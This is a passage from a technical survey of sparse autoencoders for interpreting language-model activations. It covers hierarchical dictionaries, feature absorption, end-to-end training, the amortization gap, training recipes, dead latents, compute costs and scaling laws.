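*Feature Hedging* proposes balancing hedging against absorption by adjusting the weight of the inner prefixes in the loss. In a general latent's encoder row, hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature and absorption adds a negative one. Lowering the weight reduces hedging but allows more absorption, so at some weight the two should cancel. In a synthetic hierarchy with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents.

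On Gemma-2-2B, the team used five prefixes and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. A factor of about 0.75 (an innermost weight of 0.32) improved classification using few latents and reduced splitting compared with both equal weights and an ordinary dictionary, while absorption stayed low. But removing misleading cues worked better with weights closer to equal, and Bussmann and colleagues had also found that smaller inner weights worsened results on this test. The cancellation is also limited in principle, because general latents with different numbers of specific latents beneath them may need different weights.

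According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

### Other routes to hierarchy

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this relation into the autoencoder. A TopK encoder chooses k parent latents. Each parent has its own small autoencoder, which works in a low-dimensional subspace and runs only when the parent is active. This small autoencoder contributes at most one child latent, so the representation of "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" direction and a correction for the breed.

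The gate prevents a child latent from firing when its parent is inactive. A different parent latent can still take over the direction, so the gate does not entirely rule out absorption. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the design reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder and did less damage to the language model's predictions. It also adds little computation, because only k of the small autoencoders run on each token. However, each of the k active parents can have an active child, so a gated dictionary can have twice the L0 of a TopK dictionary with the same k.

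*Digging Deeper* (2026) uses the same kind of gate but allows several children per parent. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that firing patterns alone are not enough to identify parents, since a latent that fires on most tokens would look like the parent of almost any other, so it also requires the parent's column to point partly along the child's concept. *SAE++* (2026) applies cascaded autoencoders to visual concepts at several levels in models that process both images and text.

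Other methods keep a flat dictionary but change how it is trained or how activations are encoded. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each activation separately, so that the same property can activate different latents on different tokens. It adds a penalty for such inconsistency across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit. Later sections cover this and other stronger encoders, as well as the search for groups among the latents of a finished dictionary.

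In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the training text instead, replacing 30% of the tokens at random with "..." before running the language model to break up common word combinations. They tested this on Matryoshka dictionaries of 4,096 latents, using a score on which 100 means no absorption. For Gemma-2-2B, masking raised the score from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20 and from 97.4 to 98.8 at 40, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 at 80. For Pythia-160M, it raised the score by 0.6 to 2.4 points at all four L0 values tested. Classifiers built on the latents also did slightly better on data unlike their training data.

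These gains are small, and the paper gives no error ranges for the absorption scores. The explanation is also incomplete. Masking can separate words that only tend to appear together, but "short" always starts with S, and masking doesn't remove this implication, which favors absorption in the first-letter task.

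## Two sources of error: the training target and the one-pass encoder

Most of the variants described so far change how an autoencoder keeps its codes sparse, but nearly all still train on squared error and compute each code in a single pass through a simple encoder. Each of these two choices causes its own errors.

### Errors that do more damage than their size suggests

Squared error depends only on the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, but an error of a given size can change the model's output a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output depends only on the second. The errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) give the same squared error, but only the second changes the output.

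The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when the predictions are identical. It detects some damage that loss recovered misses. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. If a reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same, but the divergence is 0.3 ln 4 ≈ 0.42.

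*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that reconstruction errors harm a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random points equally far from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

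Neither shrinkage nor the accumulation of errors over many tokens explained the difference. Replacing just one token's activation with its reconstruction still caused more than twice the divergence of a random error. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a random point, but others were far worse.

Part of the explanation may be that random errors are unusually harmless. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random error typically has only about 1/√768, or 4%, of its length along any given direction. Little of the error therefore falls along the directions that later layers use.

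An autoencoder's errors are much less random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. The paper suggests that the autoencoder introduces some of the error, and that the part a linear function cannot predict may be different in kind from the rest. These findings do not explain why the structure in the errors harms predictions so much.

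### Training on the model's output

If squared error is a poor guide to what matters, one can train on the model's output instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers and compare the predictions with those of the intact model. Their end-to-end loss is

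KL + φ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Gradients flow back through the later layers to the autoencoder, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Since the loss contains no reconstruction error, the autoencoder can ignore any part of the activation that doesn't affect the output.

A second version also penalizes the squared difference between the altered and the intact model's activations at every later layer. Braun and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, which is 3.139 when the model is intact, with L0 in brackets:

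| Layer | Ordinary | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At a similar or lower L0, the new dictionaries did 39% to 71% as much damage as the ordinary ones. At layer 6, an ordinary dictionary needed an L0 of 69.4 to do as little damage as an end-to-end dictionary with an L0 of 27.5. The average similarity between a latent's column and its nearest neighbour was also lower, by 0.166 with end-to-end training and by 0.04 when the loss included later layers, which suggests less splitting.

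Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computing time does not account for the gain, since ordinary training did not noticeably improve with twice the data or with a dictionary enlarged to 76,800 latents. Automated descriptions of the latents scored about the same for ordinary training and the version with later layers when L0 was similar.

Much of the gain may be possible with less compute. In *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Adam Karvonen trained on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in the model's loss caused by the autoencoder by 20% to 50%.

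### New routes through the model

A low loss is less impressive when the dictionary was trained on the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues defend this training target by arguing that researchers should prefer the explanation that accounts for more of a network's performance. But a dictionary could produce the right output through computations that the intact model does not use.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how changing an activation can open such a route. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a property is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate affects the output but is normally 0. The difference between an activation with the property and one without it is then (1, 0). If a researcher patches in only the part of this difference along the direction (1, 1), which is (1/2, 1/2), the second coordinate rises from 0 to 1/2 and the output changes.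 The direction appears to carry the property to the output, although the intact model never uses this route.

Pure end-to-end training seems to do something similar. The end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 matched the output about as well as an ordinary one with a much higher L0, but it produced much larger errors in the activations at every later layer. Two end-to-end dictionaries trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Many sets of directions can apparently produce the same predictions, so the output alone does not identify the directions the model uses.

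Matching the later layers largely solved both problems. In the last layers, the errors were close to those of ordinary training, and different seeds gave similar latents. If the activations matched exactly from the next layer onward, any new route would have to lie within a single block. In practice they match only approximately. The extra loss terms may also make the dictionary preserve differences that don't affect the output.

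### The amortization gap

Even with a good dictionary, an encoder can produce the wrong code. For a fixed dictionary, the best sparse code for an activation x is the z that minimizes the squared error plus the sparsity penalty. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's code and this best code, measurable as the difference in their losses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the gap as a tradeoff for speed, since a trained autoencoder can return only codes its encoder can produce.

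This example uses the same three directions in the plane, with an L1 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the code's entries. For x = d₁ + d₂, the tied encoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.1, for a loss of 0.35. The best nonnegative code is (0.9, 0.9, 0), which has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19. The gap between the two losses is 0.16.

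Shrinkage makes the best code in this example differ from the true one, (1, 1, 0). Some experiments on synthetic data therefore measure how well the encoder recovers the true code instead. The distinction matters for real models, where the true code is unknown. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a smaller amortization gap does not show that the best codes describe the properties a researcher is looking for.

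### Why one pass cannot recover every code

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear encoder followed by a ReLU cannot recover all sparse codes. For nonnegative codes and an encoder without biases, the argument runs as follows:

1. N features share M dimensions, where M is smaller than N. Any combination of up to K features can occur, with K at least 2, and an ideal solver could recover every such code.
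2. Before the ReLU, the encoder's values are Az, where z is the true code and A = WD is an N × N matrix. Its rank is at most M, because the activation has only M dimensions.
3. When only feature i is present, with a value of 1, latent i must output 1. Therefore Aᵢᵢ = 1.
4. When features i and j are both present with a value of 1, latent i receives Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢⱼ and must still output 1. Therefore Aᵢⱼ = 0.
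5. Step 4 applies to every pair, so A must be the identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank N, which contradicts step 2.

The example of directions in the plane has three features in two dimensions, which is why no weights could encode all three directions and all three pairs correctly. Adding a bias cᵢ to latent i doesn't help, because Aᵢⱼ must still be 0. The latent must also stay off when another feature is present alone, so cᵢ cannot be positive, and Aᵢᵢ = 1 − cᵢ is at least 1. The matrix therefore still has rank N. JumpReLU and TopK encoders have the same limitation, because an active latent still outputs its pre-activation.

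The first premise is demanding, since real text never contains every combination of features. The proof also requires exact values, while a researcher may only need to know which latents should be active. O'Neill and colleagues note earlier theorems showing that one pass can identify the active latents with high probability if codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The rank limit also does not apply to encoders with several layers or rounds. The theorem thus shows that a gap must exist, but does not establish how large the gap is on typical activations.

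### Better codes from the same dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. Their score was the average correlation between the true and inferred values of each feature. When all methods used the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder. Inference-time optimization scored highest. It keeps the dictionary fixed and adjusts the code for each activation over many steps, here starting from the encoder's output.

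When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, inference-time optimization lost most of its advantage and scored about the same as the plain autoencoder. Sparse coding, which solves for the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than both and learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. A weak encoder may therefore do much of its damage during training, when its codes determine how the dictionary changes.

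Another approach is to build the rounds of a solver into the encoder and train the whole system together, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* does with its matching pursuit encoder. This encoder selects one column per round and, unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, does not refit all the values together afterwards.

For d₁ + d₂, with the initial tie decided in favour of d₁, four rounds give

| Round | Code | Squared error |
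|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 0, 0) | 3/4 |
| 2 | (1/2, 3/4, 0) | 3/16 |
| 3 | (7/8, 3/4, 0) | 3/64 |
| 4 | (7/8, 15/16, 0) | 3/256 |

Further rounds approach (1, 1, 0). By symmetry, the method works equally well for the other two pairs, and it encodes each single direction exactly in one round. No one-pass encoder can get all six cases right. But the rounds must run one after another, and a greedy choice can be wrong. With columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1, 1) matches the third column best, with a dot product of 1.4, even if the first two columns represent the features that produced it.

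### When the dictionary is the limit

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's. They generated activations from known features and withheld some combinations of features during training. A classifier had to predict from the codes whether one feature's value was above 0.5, including on the withheld combinations. A shortcut that relies on which features usually occur together should fail this test.

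FISTA, a faster form of iterative shrinkage, solved the problem when given the true dictionary. Classifiers on its codes were about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. Replacing only the encoders of trained autoencoders with FISTA barely improved recovery, because many columns of the learned dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions, and no solver can correct those.

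Learning the dictionary with FISTA worked for up to about 500 features. Classifiers on the resulting codes reached 92% on the new combinations, compared with 83% for linear probes on the raw activations. With 5,000 features, the method recovered the features about as poorly as the autoencoders did, despite its strong solver. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

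More training data helped FISTA but did not close the gap for autoencoders. In a test with 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, 1,000 examples were enough to raise the correlation between FISTA's codes and the true ones from about 0.5 to 0.98. The autoencoders, which included ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit variants, produced codes with no consistent advantage over raw activations for classification at any training set size.

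Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary, not inference. Their swap supports this for dictionaries that are already trained. It does not rule out that the encoder made those dictionaries worse during training, because the two train together.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute a wider set of problems to amortized inference. They found that greater sparsity usually makes absorption, splitting, dead latents and dense latents worse, with trade-offs between them. Methods that rely less on a shared encoder significantly reduced these problems. The paper proposes a compromise called the Local Amortized SAE, which groups related latents by the angles between them to avoid the full computation of optimizing every code separately.

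The encoder only partly explains absorption. When a specific latent's direction includes the general feature's direction, the dictionary needs fewer active latents, even if a perfect solver chooses the codes. Optimizing a dictionary for sparsity can therefore produce absorption without any encoder, though a weak encoder may make it worse.

### Can a strong encoder find too much?

Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because they feared that a stronger one would extract structure that the model cannot use. This concern is plausible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the bounds of Garg and colleagues to a model with a million features, 100 of them active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features, while linear probes need about 20,000. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two, so it could hold features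 that a nonlinear solver can recover but that no neuron in the next layer could read reliably in one step.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations in a transformer result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so an encoder with a single linear step is too restrictive. This argument is weak for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, because it has no later layers that could decode a feature in stages.

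To find out whether stronger encoders learn unnatural latents, O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of dictionary with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. One had a ReLU encoder, one had an encoder with a hidden layer, and one used 100 rounds of a sparse coding algorithm. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second instance used each description to predict which examples would activate that latent. The median F1 score of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

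The encoder with a hidden layer also had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the ReLU encoder, with an L0 of 31 instead of 36, but 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the ReLU encoder. The team could not explain the hidden-layer encoder's higher description scores, and had not optimized the sparse coding algorithm for a dictionary of this size. The results still count against the idea that extra encoding power makes latents incomprehensible. They are weaker evidence about what the model uses, since many latents from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model were also easy to describe.

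Classification results are similar. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared FISTA dictionaries with TopK autoencoders on eight text datasets. For Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on FISTA codes, 94.6% on TopK codes, and 95.6% on raw activations. For Pythia-70M, all three averages were between 92.2% and 92.4%. The stronger solver kept more useful information than the TopK encoder, but a classifier can use information that the language model does not use.

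Researchers could test the objection more directly by intervening on the model. On tokens where a solver activates a latent and the one-pass encoder does not, they could subtract that latent's contribution from the original activation and measure the change in the model's predictions. If the change fits the latent's meaning and is larger than the change from random edits of the same size, the solver has probably found something the model uses. If such edits rarely have this effect, Bricken and colleagues were right to be cautious.

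## Training recipes, computing cost and scaling laws

A dictionary with millions of latents can fail because most of the latents stop firing early in training or because its weights don't fit in the memory of any single processor. Researchers have developed much of the current training procedure to deal with such problems, which have little to do with the encoder or training target.

### Preparing the activations

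Training starts with running the language model on text and recording its activations at the chosen site. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so a batch of consecutive tokens would push the autoencoder's weights toward that document's topic. Training code therefore shuffles activations from many documents before forming batches. Gao and colleagues also used short passages of 64 tokens, so that each batch of 131,072 tokens covered at least 2,048 passages. They acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for the model's most interesting behaviour to appear. Bricken and colleagues found that latents became sharper and easier to interpret with more training data.

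The next step is to normalize the activations. Their scale differs between models and layers, so a learning rate or penalty coefficient that worked for one could otherwise fail for another. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of its coordinates from each activation, then scaled the result to length 1.

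Scaling each activation individually makes every token count equally, while scaling all activations by a single constant gives more weight to tokens with longer activations. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation of the first token in a passage is more than ten times as long as the others, so with a single constant, the same relative error on that token counts more than 100 times as much.

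### Initialization and optimization

Gao and colleagues initialize each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, then let the two diverge during training. This substantially reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small. To see why it helps, suppose a latent with row w and column d has just begun to fire on an activation x. As its value rises from zero, the squared error initially changes at a rate of −2d·x. If d and w are parallel, d·x is positive whenever w·x is, so firing reduces the error. If d is an unrelated random direction, d·x is negative about half the time, and in those cases training pushes the latent to stop firing.

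Most recipes use the Adam optimizer, which divides the recent average gradient of each weight by that gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. The constant prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the updates of weights with very small gradients. If a weight's gradients have a typical size of 10⁻⁹, a common default of ε = 10⁻⁸ reduces its updates to 9% of what they would be without ε. The value that Gao and colleagues often used, 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, reduces them to 62%.

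The learning rate must fall as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to 1/√n for n latents, so a dictionary four times as large needs half the rate. On GPT-4, they also had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable at higher rates. A running average of the weights made the results slightly less sensitive to the choice of rate.

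An L1 or L0 penalty usually starts at zero and increases gradually. Early in training, the latents' directions are close to random and barely reduce the reconstruction error, so a full penalty could turn many latents off before they learn anything useful. For their ReLU autoencoders on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues raised the penalty over the first 5% of training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a complete recipe for training JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used batches of 20,480 tokens. The learning rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1,000 steps, and the sparsity penalty reached full strength after 2,000 steps, or about 41 million tokens. They turned off Adam's momentum, which would otherwise keep moving a latent's weights for several steps after it had fired. Gao and colleagues kept momentum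 at its usual setting and found no major benefit from tuning it.

### Dead latents and their remedies

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay silent for the rest of training. Such dead latents waste memory and computation, and they leave the dictionary smaller than its nominal size. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had these shares:

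| Latents | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary thus had eight times as many latents as the second, but only slightly more than four times as many that fired. Some of the latents counted as dead may just be rare. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

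Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. At intervals during training, they took latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, so that these latents could fire on those inputs and reduce the error. But a latent that dies after the last round of resampling is not revived.

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, which act on dead latents throughout training. The method runs these latents separately, with an exponential in place of the ReLU, and trains them to predict the part of the activation that the working latents miss. The exponential is never flat, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient.

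Gao and colleagues use a similar auxiliary loss, called AuxK. It uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) to form an estimate ê of the main reconstruction's error, e = x − x̂. The training loss includes ‖e − ê‖² with a small weight, typically 1/32. Suppose x = (3, 1) and the working latents reconstruct it as (3, 0), so the error is (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder column (0, 1) and a pre-activation of 0.2 contributes (0, 0.2), which leaves a squared auxiliary error of 0.64. Training raises the pre-activation to reduce this error until the latent enters the top k and fires normally. The extra loss adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder's output.

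Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died in dictionaries of 2 million latents for GPT-2 small. The auxiliary loss and the matched initialization together accounted for most of the improvement. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

A low share of dead latents does not show that the rest are useful. When Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, he found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Nanda could not work out what the direction represented.

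Dead latents can also distort comparisons between methods. In early results from Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, ReLU dictionaries seemed to have less absorption than other kinds. After the team adopted Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, ReLU dictionaries had the most. The team believes a high share of dead latents caused the earlier result.

### What a large dictionary costs

An autoencoder with 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) latents for 4,096-dimensional activations has about 137 billion parameters, since its encoder and decoder matrices each have 4,096 × 2²⁴ entries. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 550 GB. Training also requires storing a gradient and two Adam values for every parameter, which brings the total to about 2.2 TB.

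Each training step involves six large matrix products. Two compute the code and the reconstruction, and the other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the code, the encoder weights and the input bias. With 4,096-dimensional inputs and 2²⁴ latents, each product takes 2 × 4,096 × 2²⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token if computed densely. All six take about 8 × 10¹¹, roughly as many as training a language model with 137 billion parameters on the same tokens. For 10 billion tokens, a processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 240 days.

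The training data are also large. An activation with 4,096 dimensions takes up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per number, so 10 billion activations need 82 TB of storage.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worried about a smaller case. An autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. If many features were rare, it might also need a substantial share of the language model's training text. They thought training it could take more compute than training the language model had.

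### Ways to reduce the cost

Sparsity greatly reduces the computation needed for five of the six matrix products. With 32 active latents, the decoder adds only 32 columns, which takes about 260,000 operations per token instead of 1.4 × 10¹¹. The gradients for inactive latents are zero, so the training code can skip them as well. Gao and colleagues wrote routines called sparse kernels to do this. Only the encoder's first product remains dense, because the program must compute every pre-activation to find the largest ones. In theory, sparsity can therefore cut computation by up to a factor of six, which would reduce the 240 days to 40.

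Sharding splits the matrices among many processors. Gao and colleagues used 512-way sharding for their dictionary of 16 million latents, which they trained on 40 billion tokens. Each of 512 processors would hold about 4.3 GB of the 2.2 TB in the example. The pre-activations for a batch of 131,072 tokens take up another 4.4 TB at 16 bits, or 8.6 GB per processor.

With sharding, each processor has only the pre-activations of its own latents, so the processors must exchange candidates to find the k largest overall. Large batches reduce this communication overhead. Gao and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

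Streaming avoids the 82 TB of storage. The language model runs during training and fills a buffer with activations. The training code draws from this buffer at random and refills it as the activations run out. A buffer of one million activations takes about 8 GB. However, every new training run must compute the activations again, unless several dictionaries train on the same stream.

None of these methods changes the number of dictionaries a researcher needs. A model with 32 layers and three sites per layer would need 96 dictionaries, totalling 53 TB of weights at the size in the example. Because the residual stream changes gradually between layers, a researcher can start a residual-stream dictionary from the trained weights of a neighbouring layer's dictionary, or train one dictionary on all 32 layers instead of 32 separate ones.

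Routing reduces the remaining encoder computation by sending each activation to only one part of the dictionary. If a router chose one of 16 parts, the dense product would take one-sixteenth of the computation, not counting the router itself. But a wrong choice would exclude latents needed to reconstruct the activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that researchers have yet to establish what structure these kinds of sharing preserve across sites.

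### Scaling laws for compute

A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as a dictionary, its training data or its computing budget grows. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the budget by a fixed factor always reduces the error by the same percentage. Researchers can use such a law to choose settings for a large training run by extrapolating from small ones.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of latents and training steps, keeping the other settings fixed. They measured quality by the training loss, which was the squared error plus the L1 penalty. With the best combination for each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law of compute. The optimal numbers of latents and steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

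Since compute is proportional to latents times steps, a compute budget 100 times as large could train ten times as many latents for ten times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues' finding implies a split that slightly favors latents, such as 12 times the latents and 8.3 times the steps, though these figures are only illustrative. They cautioned that the trend might change at higher budgets.

Anthropic's researchers used this analysis to choose the number of training steps for the run with 34 million latents, 65% of which were dead, so the lowest loss for a given budget does not guarantee an efficient dictionary. Gao and colleagues question the approach more generally because researchers use a dictionary for its latents rather than its reconstructions. They also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, which gives the best reconstruction each size can reach. Anthropic cautions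 in its Transformer Circuits Thread that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may not hold at a large enough scale.

Similar laws hold for other kinds of data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to vectors that summarize abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. It gives the error as L(C) = 3.84 C^−0.11 for k = 16 and 8.03 C^−0.16 for k = 64, where C is the number of operations used in training. Ten times the compute reduces the error by 22% for k = 16 and by 31% for k = 64.

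### Error against dictionary size and k

For TopK autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained variance as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term falls as the number of latents n grows. The second depends only on k, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. It is called the irreducible error. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.199, and for k = 128 to about 2.14 n^−0.221 + 0.177. It gives these values:

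| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limit for very large n | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 in the smallest dictionary reduces the error more than making the dictionary eight times larger does. A larger k also makes adding latents more effective. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32, but only 23 times as many at k = 128. The row for 2²⁴ latents is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest dictionary to convergence.

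The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends no longer held at k = 512. Many latents then fired on a large share of tokens, and adding more latents reduced the error much less.

The activations of larger language models are harder to reconstruct. For larger models in the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach a given error at the same k, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

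Even their largest dictionary leaves enough error to worsen the model's predictions substantially. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But the model's loss still rose to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### The error that remains at any size

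Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible term in their scaling law, because a dictionary with unlimited latents could contain a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one with a single latent. Such a dictionary would not help explain the model, however. They suggest that some parts of the activations have less structure, and may even be pure noise. When they trained autoencoders with n latents on random 768-dimensional vectors, the error fell as n^−0.04, so doubling the dictionary reduced it by less than 3%. On GPT-2 small, the exponent was about −0.26, and doubling reduced the error by about 16%. Error from a noisy component would therefore look almost constant over a realistic range of dictionary sizes.

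In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark split a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error into linear error, which a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

A missing latent can produce linear error. Suppose each activation x is made up of two features with perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, and the dictionary has a latent only for v₁. The error is then the component of x along v₂, which is a linear function of x. If the dictionary also has a latent for v₂ but it fires only above some threshold, the error depends on whether x crosses that threshold, and no linear function can predict it exactly.

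In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but at a fixed L0 the nonlinear error stayed about the same. This also held for individual tokens, and larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, although too few dictionaries were available to be sure.

Engels and his colleagues explain the pattern by adding a dense component to the usual sparse sum of features. The error then has three sources:

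x − x̂ = (features without a latent) + (dense component) + (errors the autoencoder introduces).

A larger dictionary reduces the error from features that have no latent. Error from the dense component remains, because that component needs too many directions for a sparse code to capture. A third source of error is latents with the wrong direction or value, which Engels and his colleagues suspect accounts for most of the nonlinear error.

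Two tests support a real difference between the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The latents from the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. The division is less certain, because it correctly separated artificial noise from introduced errors when the test data came from a real dictionary's reconstructions, but not when the data were sums of random directions.

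The team kept the dictionaries fixed and chose the codes with a stronger encoder, a greedy solver called gradient pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor codes are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that error, but wrong decoder directions remain a possible cause because the solver could not change them. The team suggests adding a small dense component to the autoencoder, alongside the sparse code, as one remedy.

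### Rare features and continuous ones

Scaling could also stall because the remaining features are too rare. Suppose all features have the same size, and the i-th most common occurs on a share of tokens proportional to i^−1.2. A dictionary with latents for the n most common features leaves an error proportional to n^−0.2. Making the dictionary ten times larger removes 37% of the error, but its rarest feature then occurs one-sixteenth as often, so it would take 16 times as much text to provide the same number of examples.

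Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore needed only about four times as many tokens. They point out that this cannot continue indefinitely, because the number of training examples per latent would approach zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training on specialized text, or giving more weight to examples with a high loss, helps autoencoders learn rare concepts.

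Quantities that vary continuously may instead use up latents without limit. Suppose a model represents such a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, much as some models arrange the days of the week, and the autoencoder reconstructs each point with the nearest of several evenly spaced directions. The average squared error falls from about 0.032 with 10 directions to 0.008 with 20.

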